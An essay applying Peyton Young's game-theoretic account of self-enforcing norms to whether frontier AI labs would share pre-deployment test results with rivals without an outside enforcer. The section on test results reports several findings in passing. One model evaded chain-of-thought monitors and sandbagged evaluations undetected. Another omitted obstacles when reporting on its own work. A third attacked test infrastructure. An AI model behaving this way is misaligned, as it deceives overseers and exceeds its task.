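# Can Peyton Young's theory of norms explain AI developers sharing pre-deployment test results without an enforcer?

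## The question and the background it needs

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general AI models. Before releasing a model, it runs pre-deployment tests, which measure the model's dangerous capabilities, the strength of its safeguards and its behavior. Sometimes the tests reveal something worrying, and the lab has to decide whom to tell.

OpenAI faced that decision in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 1, 2026) announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one expert-led test, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened an HTML file. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's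 development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the protections, then released Astra on September 3.

OpenAI wrote that notice for the public. In it, OpenAI said it was reporting two newly found flaws to the people who maintain the affected software, but did not mention privately contacting Anthropic, Google or any other rival. A few weeks before such a notice, a lab would have the results but would not have published anything. Its rivals might be close to finishing a similar model. A warning would help them test for the right thing before release, but it would also show them how far ahead the lab is and perhaps give them time to catch up. In the case considered here, no regulator or court would penalise the lab for keeping quiet.

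Under a sharing norm, each frontier AI lab gives its pre-deployment test results to rival labs and expects theirs in return. In *The Evolution of Social Norms*, the economist H. Peyton Young (2015) describes norms as self-enforcing, in the sense that people want to follow a norm if they expect others to follow it. Can Young's account explain how a sharing norm would last when no outside body punishes a lab that stops sharing, and only that lab gains from stopping?

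### What a test result contains

Labs publish test results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a model's release. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a biology exercise from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a November 2026 model. Participants used the model to work through two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had tested that September. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also recorded that the model cited literature of only shallow relevance and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

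Anthropic used evidence of this sort to decide that Mythos 5.2 fell short of a threshold it calls CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 ties that threshold to the synthesis of novel chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision about Mythos 5.2 but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have changed it. His complaint matters for sharing because a rival that receives only the verdict "below CB-2" learns much less than one that also receives the scores, the method and the reasoning connecting them.

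Another lab also needs to know the conditions of a test, because it could easily misread the score without them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks a model to write working attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, a problem called contamination, so it built a new set from 20 flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It also gave the model looser access than an ordinary user would get.

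Those figures concern capability. OpenAI also tested safeguards, and reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in a set of tests that try to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To test behaviour, the company gave models very hard security tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

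Some of the findings about the new model were unfavourable. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, that Astra had become harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before answering. When testers pushed the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without being caught. OpenAI also found that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its own work, and included this finding in the system card that Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

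A lab could have left out findings like these and still truthfully claimed to have shared test results. Withholding therefore means skipping the tests, keeping all the results private, or sharing only the favourable ones.

### Testing, sharing and publishing

"Safety testing and transparency" covers at least three practices, and a lab has different reasons for each, though people often talk about them as one.

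Testing a model before release has some value to a lab even if no other lab does it. The lab learns about the model it is about to sell and can fix the worst problems before customers or attackers find them. Publishing the results makes them available to everyone, including customers, regulators, journalists and people who might misuse them, so the lab cannot withhold them from a particular rival.

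Private sharing with rivals falls between testing and publication. The lab chooses who receives the information and can stop sending it to any one of them. It can also share earlier and in more detail than a public document would allow. The sharing norm concerns this practice. A lab has to test before it has anything to share, and publication limits the value of sharing because rivals no longer need to be told a result once it is public.

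The length of that head start varies. The evaluation group METR (2026) examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 before release and dated its observations September 23, but its summary did not appear until November 9. METR and Anthropic therefore had findings about a frontier model nearly seven weeks before the public did. A warning would have been much more useful to a rival in late September than in mid-November.

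METR's work also shows that sharing results with an outside evaluator differs from sharing them with a rival. METR tested the model under an unpaid agreement, drafted its own summary, and let Anthropic review and edit it before signing off on the final version. METR does not sell a competing model and has no frontier test results of its own to give back, so the arrangement lacks the exchange of results that is central to the sharing norm.

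The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) makes a related distinction between incident reporting and information sharing. Incident reporting runs one way, from a company to an authority, usually because a law or agreement requires it after a specific event. Information sharing is ongoing and reciprocal, and it depends on trust. The Forum, an industry association whose members have a voluntary sharing agreement, warns that such sharing quickly loses value if participants fear competitive disadvantage, legal liability or a regulator's penalty. This is the basic difficulty with the sharing norm, though the warning does not establish how large the disadvantage is.

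### Payoffs, equilibria and three small games

Young uses game theory, the study of situations in which the outcome for each party depends on what the others do. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one party. It can reflect money, delay, embarrassment or the satisfaction of having kept one's word. A best response is the choice that gives a party its highest payoff, given what the others choose. In a Nash equilibrium, every party's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so no party can gain by changing its choice alone.

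An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and a game can have more than one equilibrium. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, they pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and they crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. Neither driver cares much which one they reach. This is a coordination game, a situation with several equilibria in which each party does best by matching what it expects the others to do.

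In some coordination games the parties do care. Young quotes David Hume's example of two men who row a boat together without having promised each other they would. Suppose both want to cross a river, and the boat goes in circles if only one rows. Each wants to row if the other will, and to rest if the other won't. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt: a coordination game in which joint cooperation is best for all but cooperating alone is worse than not cooperating. Both men rowing is an equilibrium, but unfortunately both resting is one too.

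A shared kitchen can instead be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, though all prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Two flatmates would both prefer a clean kitchen to a dirty one, but each would like it best if the other did the cleaning. Each is better off leaving the dishes whatever the other does, so the kitchen stays dirty, although both would rather have shared the work.

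Some made-up numbers make it easier to see how similar these last two games are. The payoffs below are for one of the two people, and the other person's are the mirror image.

| What the two people do | Rowing the boat | Cleaning the kitchen |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both do the work | 3 | 3 |
| I work, the other does not | 0 | 0 |
| The other works, I do not | 1 | 4 |
| Neither works | 1 | 1 |

If the other man rows, I get 3 by rowing and 1 by resting, so I row. If the other flatmate cleans, I get 3 by cleaning and 4 by not cleaning, so I don't clean. In both games, if the other person does nothing, I get 1 by doing nothing and 0 by doing the work, so I do nothing.

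The columns differ in only one entry, the payoff from doing nothing while the other person works. With the other three entries fixed, the game is an assurance game if that payoff is below 3 and a prisoner's dilemma if it is above 3. For the labs, this entry is the payoff from withholding results while rivals go on sharing theirs. It includes the private gain, which is any benefit of withholding that goes only to the lab that withholds, such as an earlier release. The existence of a private gain does not settle which game the labs are in, because the man who rests in the boat also saves himself some effort, yet he would still rather row if he trusted the other to row.

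### Who does the enforcing

Most accounts of how norms survive mention punishment, and it matters who does the punishing. Panther (1998), in *Non-Legal Sanctions*, sorts the possible punishers, largely following the legal scholar Robert Ellickson. For example, a man might borrow money from a friend and be able to get away without repaying it.

His conscience may trouble him enough that he repays. Panther calls this first-party control, because the penalty comes from the same person who considers breaking the rule. The friend may refuse ever to lend to him again, which is second-party control, a sanction by the person he wronged. The usual second-party sanction is to end the exchange, at least for long enough that cheating would leave him worse off. Third-party control comes from someone who lost nothing by the default, such as a judge, or neighbours who hear the story and start to avoid him.

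A third-party enforcer is someone outside the exchange, such as a regulator, a court or a standards body, who penalises those who break the norm. If the other labs respond to a lab that withholds, for example by no longer sharing with it, that is a peer response. When a lab withholds from everyone, all its rivals are worse off, and Panther would class anything they do in return as second-party control, even if several of them act. The case is a little less clear when a lab withholds from a single rival and the rest also stop sharing with it, because the rest are then punishing on someone else's behalf, as the neighbours do. They are still members of the exchange, though, and nobody has appointed an enforcer.

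Other norms seem to need no punishment from anyone. A driver who switches to the wrong side of the road risks a crash whether or not other people disapprove. Young says that pure coordination in general requires no punishment of deviants, because failing to coordinate itself leaves them worse off. *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions* (Posner and Rasmusen, 1999) lists "automatic" sanctions alongside guilt, shame and the costly penalties that people impose on one another.

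Writers disagree about whether a rule is a "norm" if nobody is punished for breaking it. *The Evolution of Norms* uses the word only for rules backed by sanctions, on the grounds that sociologists would find it odd to call anything else a norm. Panther also ties social norms to sanctions, and suggests keeping the word "convention" for rules that hold without them. Young (2007), in *Social Norms*, uses "norm" for both, because he finds too many gradations between them for a clean division. Much of this disagreement is about terminology, but Panther's distinction gives a useful test for any particular practice, which is whether someone would benefit from breaking the rule if everyone else carried on as before.

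### Two readings of "without an enforcer"

The phrase "without an enforcer" can mean two things, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

"Without an enforcer" can mean that there is no third-party enforcer, which this report calls the no-enforcer reading. No regulator fines a lab for withholding results, no court hears a complaint, and no standards body removes the lab from a list. Rival labs can still respond by withholding their own results, sharing less or later, or telling others what happened. A lab considering withholding therefore has to weigh its private gain against how its rivals may respond.

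The phrase can also mean that nobody can respond to a defector. On this no-response reading, rivals go on sharing with a lab that has stopped, either because they cannot tell or because they have no way to treat it differently. Panther's test then applies directly, and the lab would have to prefer sharing even though its rivals would treat it no worse for withholding. Its only reasons to share would be its own standards or a loss caused by the withholding itself, as driving on the wrong side of the road causes a crash.

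Real cases may not fit neatly under one reading, because rivals can respond to withheld results only if they notice. Every rival can see when a lab that has always sent its results sends nothing, but they may not notice for months if it sends only its flattering results. Until they do, they will treat it as an honest partner, even though they are free to cut it off.

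## What Young means by a self-enforcing norm

Young's 2015 paper defines a social norm as a pattern of behavior that everyone in a group follows, expects the others to follow, and wants to follow if they expect the others to. This last condition is what Young means by "self-enforcing". Each person who conforms also confirms what the rest expected.

These three parts alone would wrongly count some common habits as norms. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, expect their neighbours to do the same, and want to do it, but they would carry on if they heard that the neighbours had stopped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) uses tooth brushing as an example of a common habit that does not depend on what people expect of each other. Young excludes such habits with a separate condition that a norm must belong to a situation with several equilibria, so the group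 could have settled on something else.

Young traces the idea to David Hume's 1739 discussion of property. Hume writes that it is in his interest to leave another man's goods alone, provided the other man does the same, and neither has to promise anything. People come to rely on the rule slowly, as they repeatedly experience the inconvenience of breaking it. Young reads this as an early account of a repeated game, in which people face the same problem many times and learn from what happened before. Frontier labs are in a repeated game too, since each releases one model after another.

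### Lewis's stricter test

The philosopher David Lewis made Hume's idea precise in *Convention* (1969). In his first definition, a regularity in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do. Young's three parts are nearly the same, and in 2007 he credited Lewis for them. But Lewis also requires that people prefer to conform because they face a coordination problem and general conformity is a "coordination equilibrium".

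In a Nash equilibrium, nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. A coordination equilibrium also requires that nobody would be better off if any one other person had chosen differently. On a road where everyone keeps right, I don't want to switch to the left, and I don't want the driver coming towards me to switch either.

The boat and kitchen payoffs used earlier show how much difference this makes. Each entry below gives my payoff before and after one person changes what they do.

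| Starting point | I alone switch | The other alone switches | Type of outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Both row | 3 to 1 | 3 to 0 | Coordination equilibrium |
| Neither rows | 1 to 0 | 1 to 1 | Coordination equilibrium |
| Both clean | 3 to 4 | 3 to 0 | Not an equilibrium |
| Neither cleans | 1 to 0 | 1 to 4 | Equilibrium only |

The dirty kitchen is an equilibrium but not a coordination equilibrium, because I would prefer my flatmate to start cleaning. Lewis says the same of the prisoner's dilemma, where both prisoners confess and each wishes the other had kept quiet.

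The idle boat barely passes the test, because a man who is resting gains nothing if the other rows alone. In the stag hunt, Lewis likewise accepts that hunters follow a convention whether they always stay together to catch a stag or always split up to catch rabbits, even though the rabbit hunters eat badly. His final definition is a little stricter, because it requires everyone to prefer that the others conform. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Seumas Miller points out that a rabbit hunter has no such preference. Whether or not rabbit hunting counts as a convention, a group can stay in a poor arrangement because no member gains by being the only one to leave it.

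Lewis and Young also use Hume's rowers a bit differently. Lewis's two men are already rowing and need to find the same rhythm. Neither cares which rhythm they choose, and neither would rather rest. The payoffs above describe two men who would each rather rest if the other isn't going to row. Both are coordination problems, but the second requires much more trust.

Lewis gives an extreme example of how much trust an equilibrium can require. A millionaire offers to divide his fortune among a thousand men if each sends him $10. If even one does not, he keeps whatever the others send. Everyone sending the money is an equilibrium, and a very profitable one for the men. Lewis says he would keep his $10. Each man would want to send the money if he expected the other 999 to, but nobody could reasonably expect that.

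### Why an equilibrium is not yet a norm

Young gives a different reason why an equilibrium may fall short of a norm. Suppose two people are dividing a dollar. Each names an amount, and each gets that amount if the two add up to a dollar or less. Otherwise both get nothing.

If two people are dividing a dollar and one asks for 43 cents and the other for 57, neither can gain by changing only their own demand. The first person would get less by asking for 42 cents and nothing by asking for 44. Their demands are therefore in equilibrium, but Young does not call a 43–57 split a norm, because it is specific to these two people. An equal split is a norm because it is the usual thing to do in such games and everyone knows it.

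This common knowledge helps people reach agreement. Young cites experiments in which two players had to agree on how to divide a pile of chips before time ran out. When a chip was worth the same to both players, most pairs split the chips equally. When a chip was worth more money to one player than to the other, an equal split of the chips and an equal split of the money were both plausibly fair. The players had no norm for choosing between them, and they failed to agree much more often.

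Two labs could reach something like the 43–57 arrangement by swapping certain test results on terms that suit them both, and neither might have any reason to stop. That would be an equilibrium between two companies, but a sharing norm among frontier labs would also require the others to know the practice and expect it of each other, including a lab that had never dealt with them before.

### What keeps a norm in place

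Young's 2007 text lists three mechanisms that keep people to a norm. The first is pure coordination, as when I drive on the left to avoid an accident. The second is the threat of disapproval or punishment. If I push to the front of a queue, the people waiting will object. The third is internalisation, where people come to hold the norm as their own standard. They avoid littering even where nobody can see them, and may think worse of themselves for not tipping at a foreign restaurant they will never revisit. In Panther's terms, this is first-party control.

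In 2015 Young keeps coordination and social pressure as mechanisms, does not list internalised standards separately, and adds signalling and reference points. People follow some norms to send a signal. American politicians wear flag pins to show that they are patriotic, and the practice continues because voters might think badly of a politician without one. Other norms supply a reference point, a common value that people fall back on when making a decision. The United States changed its pension rules in the early 1960s so that people could retire at any age from 62 to 65 for about the same expected benefits. Yet the number of people retiring at exactly 65 remained unusually high until well into the 1990s.

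Young does not present his list of mechanisms as complete, and he thinks several often support the same norm. But when a norm goes against someone's immediate self-interest, Young says, it is sustained by the prospect of social punishment, including disapproval, ostracism and loss of status.

Pure coordination norms, such as driving on the same side of the road, need no punishment to sustain them. Retiring at 65 doesn't seem to need any either, but the people who did so had little to gain from retiring at 63. A lab might gain a great deal by withholding its test results if that let it release a model a month earlier, so a reference point like 65 would probably not be enough on its own to make the lab share them.

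An internalised standard could keep a developer from withholding results even when nobody is watching. But a developer with a firm enough standard would share its results whatever it expected its rivals to do. Sharing would then resemble brushing one's teeth, which people do regardless of what others do, more than driving on the left, which they do because others do. It counts as part of a self-enforcing norm only if the developer's commitment weakens when it thinks others have given up.

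### A narrow and a broad reading

"Coordination-equilibrium account" can therefore describe two rather different theories.

On the narrow reading, people conform because a mismatch itself leaves them worse off. *Social Coordination and Social Change* (Young, 1996) uses a model of this kind. People from different social classes meet, and each proposes a set of rules for dealing with one another. If they all propose the same rules, they go ahead and everyone benefits; otherwise they get nothing. Nobody in the model punishes anyone. A norm is a state in which every group that meets proposes the same rules.

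On the broad reading, a norm is any pattern that people do best to follow given everything others will do, including how they treat someone who breaks it. Young's 2015 account is closer to this reading. He requires a positive feedback loop, in which each person has more reason to conform as more people conform, whether or not the prospect of punishment creates that loop.

Other writers have broadened Lewis's account in a similar way. The economist Robert Sugden gives the example of two academics who swap houses every summer. Each would find it easier to leave the other's house in a mess, so a single swap is a prisoner's dilemma. If they expect to keep swapping, each can look after the house for as long as the other does, and retaliate for a while if the other stops. Sugden calls this a convention, but it doesn't meet Lewis's definition, because each academic always prefers the other to cooperate,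 even when the strategy requires retaliation. According to the encyclopedia's entry on convention, Sugden and Peter Vanderschraaf can include such cases by dropping one clause from Lewis's definition, and Vanderschraaf thinks the result is closer to Hume's account.

The boundary isn't perfectly clear in Lewis's own book. In one of his coordination problems, a few firms dominate a market and are content to keep their prices in line. A firm that charges more than the others loses customers, and one that charges less threatens its competitors, who Lewis says will retaliate. He is willing to call their tacit understanding a convention, although fear of retaliation is part of what keeps prices up. If retaliation is certain enough, one can count it as part of the payoff from cutting prices, and the situation then looks like coordination.

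For the sharing norm, it is better to treat retaliation separately and ask where it comes from. Neither the narrow nor the broad reading requires a regulator. The narrow reading could explain sharing even if labs had no way to respond to a lab that withheld its results. The broad reading covers more cases because it also includes rivals' responses, but relying on it requires showing that rivals would respond.

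### Driving, queuing and duelling

Driving fits the narrow reading almost perfectly. Police punish people for driving on the wrong side, but Lewis argues that this makes no important difference. If he expected everyone else to drive on the left, he would drive there too, even if the highway patrol objected. Fines aren't needed to keep drivers following the convention, and they would be too weak to make drivers break it.

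Queuing is different because if everyone else kept waiting quietly, I would benefit from pushing in, since I would get served sooner. I wait because people would be angry if I didn't. Queuing still has several equilibria, since a crowd can also settle into everyone pushing, and it still satisfies Young's three-part definition. It needs the broad reading because the norm depends on that anger. Young adds that researchers disagree about why bystanders punish, though there is evidence that they sometimes do so even when it leaves them considerably worse off.

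Duelling shows how strong such pressure can be. For several centuries, a European gentleman who ignored an insult or refused a challenge risked losing his honour. Both men might have preferred not to fight, but each would rather face a sword or a pistol than the contempt of people he knew. If those people had not cared, almost nobody would have had reason to fight. Duelling therefore satisfies only the broad reading, although no court or other official body enforced it.

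Officials often tried to stop dueling. Young cites nine attempts to enforce a ban in nineteenth-century France, all of which failed. The legislators and journalists who might have led a change had public reputations to lose, so they were among the people least able to refuse a duel. This is good evidence that a norm can survive without a third-party enforcer, and even when officials try to suppress it. It also suggests that such a norm may require people to do harmful things.

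### Crop shares in Illinois

Those three cases are fairly easy to classify. Young's best statistical evidence comes from farming, where the parties are businesses and the norm affects how much money they make.

Under a crop-share contract, a landowner lets a tenant farm the land and takes a fixed share of the harvest as rent. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, studied a survey of Illinois farm leases from 1995. Of 1,704 responses, 935 described crop-share contracts. In principle, the parties could have agreed on any division, and on a different one for each crop. In the north of the state, 94.8% of 781 contracts gave the tenant exactly half. In the south, 53.5% of 142 contracts gave the tenant two-thirds, 31.0% gave three-fifths and only 14.0% gave half.

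This is partly because soil in the south is poorer on average, so a tenant there needs a larger share to earn a comparable income. But soil also varies a lot within each region. In a typical northern county, the best farms could produce nearly twice as much per acre as the worst, yet almost all farms there used an equal split. Farms with similar soil on opposite sides of the regional boundary often used different shares.

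A made-up example shows why economists find this odd. Suppose the same work produces a crop worth 100 on one farm and 200 on another. If each crop is split equally between owner and tenant, the first tenant gets 50 and the second gets 100. If 50 is enough to attract a tenant, the owner of the better farm could offer a quarter of the crop and still find one. Yet in northern Illinois, owners of better farms nearly always offer half.

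Young and Burke consider several other explanations. The terms for seed, fertiliser and machinery are nearly as uniform as the shares, so the parties don't appear to make up the difference elsewhere in the contract. Wages outside farming are lower in the south, so they would not force owners there to offer more.

A remaining possibility is that the best farmers end up on the best land, so their extra income rewards skill. Burke (2015), in *The Distributional Effects of Contractual Norms*, tested this with records from more than 6,000 Illinois farms between 1980 and 1994 and found no support for it. Tenants on better land kept a sizable part of the income that came from the soil, even after she allowed for differences in their labour, other inputs and the riskiness of their returns. The custom therefore seems to change who gets the money.

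Burke suggests that a landowner puts up with this because familiar terms save both sides from a long negotiation, which could sour the relationship before the work has begun. Someone who proposes the usual share also signals that they will be easy to deal with. This mostly fits the narrow reading, with some signalling added. The landowner and tenant need to agree, the customary share gives them terms to agree on, and failing to agree hurts them both even if the neighbours do nothing.

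I think the crop shares are an imperfect guide to the labs, though. An owner who wants three-quarters of the harvest needs the tenant to accept the contract, whereas a lab can withhold its results without anyone's agreement. And once the owner and tenant have signed, either can go to court if the other fails to hand over the agreed share. Custom settles which terms they choose, and contract law helps ensure they keep to them. Without an enforcer, a norm of sharing test results would have to both settle the terms and keep labs to them.

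### Does the definition explain anything?

One could object that Young has only given the behaviour a new name. If "self-enforcing" means that each lab wants to share its test results when it expects the others to, then saying that labs share because sharing is a self-enforcing norm seems to repeat what it was meant to explain.

The encyclopedia's entry on social norms makes a version of this objection to all theories that treat norms as equilibria. Such theories do not by themselves explain why people prefer to conform when others do. The reason is obvious for language, because speakers want to be understood, but not for cooperation, where someone who expects everyone else to cooperate may be tempted to cheat if nobody is checking. Cristina Bicchieri's rival account therefore adds beliefs about what other people think one ought to do. The entry also points out that calling a norm an equilibrium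 does not show how people reached it, which Young's evolutionary model is meant to explain.

I think the objection applies to the definition but not to the rest of the theory. To explain a particular norm, Young has to name the mechanism that makes conforming worthwhile, and he can be wrong about it. He also makes predictions that don't follow from the definition. One, which he calls "compression", is that where there is a norm, people's choices should vary less than their circumstances do. Burke's records could have shown that tenants on good land earned no more than they deserved for their work, in which case the contracts would have been uniform only in their stated shares.

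Young also discusses evidence that he acknowledges is weaker. Munshi and Myaux followed contraceptive use for 11 years in 70 villages in rural Bangladesh, where Muslims and Hindus lived side by side. A woman was more likely to use contraception if more women of her own religion did, but her use was not significantly connected with use by women of the other religion. This looks like two separate norms, but women may simply have learned about contraception from their friends, who mostly shared their religion.

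The same problem arises with the labs. If several of them start sharing results in the same year, they may be following a norm, or they may be responding separately to a new law or to customers who have all begun asking the same questions. Their matching behaviour needs an explanation, but it isn't enough to establish which one is correct.

### A checklist for the labs

Young's account, with the additions from Lewis, gives four conditions to check:

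1. **Several equilibria.** Some other pattern would also sustain itself, for example one in which every lab keeps its results private.
2. **A best response to conform.** A lab that expects the others to share does better by sharing than by withholding. On the narrow reading, this has to be true even if the others would not react. On the broad reading, their reactions count.
3. **Shared expectations.** The labs expect sharing from each other as members of a group, and each knows that the others expect it too.
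4. **Behaviour that would change if the expectations did.** A lab that became convinced its rivals had stopped sharing would have much less reason to continue.

The first and last of these conditions are easy to confuse. The first, that there are several equilibria, describes the situation, while the last concerns why a particular party conforms. Driving always has two equilibria, keeping left and keeping right, but a driver who kept right only out of fear of the police would do so whatever other drivers did. Similarly, a lab might share its test results because its founders insist on it, even if most labs share only because others do.

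The last condition is hard to check while a norm is working, because nobody's expectations are changing. The end of foot binding in China suggests what to look for. Parents bound their daughters' feet for centuries because they feared the girls would not otherwise find good husbands, and imperial edicts failed to stop them. Reformers then campaigned publicly about the harm and set up societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The practice almost disappeared within a generation, as one would expect if families had followed it largely because of what they expected from other families.

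Even a clear change in the labs' behaviour might be difficult to interpret. If one lab stops sharing test results and a rival soon stops too, the rival may be punishing the first lab, or it may have concluded that it will get nothing in return. An outsider couldn't tell which, because the rival's only visible action in either case is to stop sharing.

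## Whether sharing test results is a coordination problem or a dilemma

On the narrow reading, Young's account explains sharing only if a lab that expects its rivals to share their test results does better by sharing its own, even if nobody would react to its withholding them. That depends on what the lab loses by sharing, what it gets in return and who can read the results.

Suppose two labs each have a model nearly ready for release. Let v be the value to a lab of seeing its rival's results, which might reveal a danger it had not thought to test for. Let c be what a lab loses by sharing its own results, including staff time, time spent on legal checks, and whatever the rival learns about how far ahead the lab is. If v is 4 and c is 1, each lab gains 3 when both share.

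The labs could publish their results, or they could swap them, so that each lab receives its rival's results only if it sends its own. The payoffs below are for one lab, and the rival's are symmetric.

| What the two labs do | Everyone can read the results | Only sharers receive results |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both share | 3 | 3 |
| This lab shares, the rival withholds | -1 | -1 |
| This lab withholds, the rival shares | 4 | 0 |
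| Neither shares | 0 | 0 |

When everyone can read the results, a lab does better by 1 if it withholds its own, whatever its rival does, because it saves c and can still read anything the rival posts. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the shared kitchen. Making the results more useful would not remove the incentive to withhold. If v were 100, each lab would get 99 if both shared, but a lab that withheld while its rival shared would get 100.

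In a swap, a lab that withholds gets 0 whatever its rival does. It should share if it expects the rival to share, since it then gets 3, and withhold if it expects the rival to withhold. This makes the swap an assurance game. The lab needs little trust to take part, because sharing is the better bet if it thinks the rival is at least 25% likely to share.

The payoff of -1 for sharing alone is based on the assumption that the lab has already spent resources preparing its results when the rival turns down the swap. If the only loss came from the rival reading the results, a lab would lose nothing by making an offer that was turned down.

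Whether leaving a lab out of the swap is itself a punishment depends on the procedure. If the two labs give their results to someone who passes them on only when both sets have arrived, a lab that sends nothing receives nothing, and no rival has to decide to punish it. This fits the narrow reading, much as an Illinois landowner and tenant who cannot agree on shares both go without a contract. But if the labs send results separately, the rival has to notice that nothing came back and then choose to stop sending its own. This peer response works only if the labs expect to deal with each other again.

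### Swapping know-how in the steel industry

Some competing companies swap valuable information. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at 11 American steel minimills, which make steel by melting scrap. Ten of the companies routinely traded technical know-how with other producers, sometimes including direct competitors. Some trained a competitor's workers for free.

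The managers said they traded information rather than giving it away. One at Bayou Steel said that how much they told another company depended on what that company knew. Nobody kept a tally, but an engineer who accepted help felt obliged to return it. Engineers also withheld anything they thought vital to their own company's position.

The eleventh company, Quanex, did not trade or allow plant visits. It told von Hippel that it had nothing to learn from the minimills, although some of the other companies disagreed. A frontier lab with a long lead might feel the same way. If v were only 2 for the leader, the leader would gain 1 from the exchange, even if a lab further behind gained 5. The exchange would then depend on the leader's payoff.

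Von Hippel contrasts this trading with "collective invention", the economist Robert Allen's term for the way ironmakers in nineteenth-century England published the designs and performance of their furnaces. Publishing like this resembles the first column of the table, where a company can read everything and contribute nothing. Von Hippel suspected that the ironmakers had really been trading and had published only what was no longer worth keeping secret.

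The minimills show that rivals can sustain an exchange of information, but von Hippel had to rely on what managers told him about their own trading. The information also differed from a lab's test results, because a better way to roll steel is good news for the company that discovers it, whereas a dangerous test result may embarrass the lab.

Sharing results does not always create a prisoner's dilemma. *Private-Collective Innovation and the Fragility of Knowledge Sharing* (Gächter, von Krogh and Haefliger, 2006) models two innovators deciding whether to make their knowledge public, as open-source programmers do. An innovator who conceals can still learn from one who shares, and may be able to sell the combined knowledge. But the concealer can earn this extra profit only if the other innovator shares, and the model assumes that mutual sharing adds further value. The result is a coordination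 game with several equilibria.

For the labs, the further value would have to come from something they can only do together, such as agreeing on a fix for a flaw in both AI models. A lab that only wants to compare the two sets of results can do so without sharing its own. When Gächter and colleagues tested their model in an experiment, sharing was fragile, though in some situations people shared much more than predicted from self-interest.

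### Adding a private gain

So far, a lab's only reason to withhold has been to avoid c. Suppose it also gets a private gain, g, whenever it withholds, perhaps by keeping customers whom a bad result would have scared off. In the swap, withholding then yields g instead of 0. If a lab expects its rival to share, sharing yields v - c, or 3, so sharing remains an equilibrium only if g is at most 3.

A smaller private gain can still cause trouble, because it raises the confidence a lab needs before it will share. The rival must be at least (c + g)/v likely to share, which gives these thresholds:

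| Private gain g | How likely the rival must be to share |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 100% |

When g is 2, both labs still prefer exchanging results to not exchanging them. But both withhold if each thinks the other is only 60% likely to share. Which equilibrium lasts when labs occasionally make mistakes is a separate question.

### Gains from getting ahead

If g is above 3, sharing is no longer an equilibrium, but the labs may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. That depends on whether the gain is positional, meaning it comes from getting ahead of a rival.

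Suppose withholding lets a lab release its model a month earlier. If customers will pay for the extra month whatever the rival is selling, both labs can earn g. If customers choose whichever model comes out first, the gain is positional. A lab that withholds alone takes g from its rival, and if both withhold, neither earns it. The payoffs below are for the swap with a private gain of 4.

| What the two labs do | Both can earn the gain | The gain is positional |
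|---|---:|---:|
| Both share | 3 | 3 |
| This lab shares, the rival withholds | -1 | -5 |
| This lab withholds, the rival shares | 4 | 4 |
| Neither shares | 4 | 0 |

In both columns, a lab does better by withholding, whatever it expects the other to do. When both can earn the gain, each gets 4 if neither shares and only 3 if both do. This is not a dilemma, because neither lab wants the sharing norm, although the public might. When the gain is positional, both labs get 0 if neither shares and would prefer the 3 they would get if both shared, which is a prisoner's dilemma. The limit of 3 on g and the confidence thresholds are the same in both cases.

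If competition were so strong that a lab cared only about its lead, the lab would always withhold, because it would count every benefit to its rival as a loss. Even with no private gain, mutual sharing would be worth 3 - 3 = 0 to it. Withholding while the rival shared would be worth 1, because the rival would have lost c and gained nothing.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants raced each other by repeatedly choosing between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. An Unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and had a higher immediate payoff, but it also raised that player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

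The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, although they had expected people to play more safely when the risk was higher. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

The evidence linking Unsafe play to the opponent's last choice is stronger than the evidence linking it to being ahead. In an analysis of 338 participants, the opponent's last choice predicted Unsafe play whether or not the analysis adjusted for a participant's first move. The effect of being ahead was only just significant with that adjustment and not significant without it. The researchers had not planned either analysis in advance. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a serious AI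 accident could hurt everyone.

### Formats, tests and bad results

A lab that follows the sharing norm tests in a way others can understand, runs the tests before release, and reveals what it finds. Each of these actions has different payoffs.

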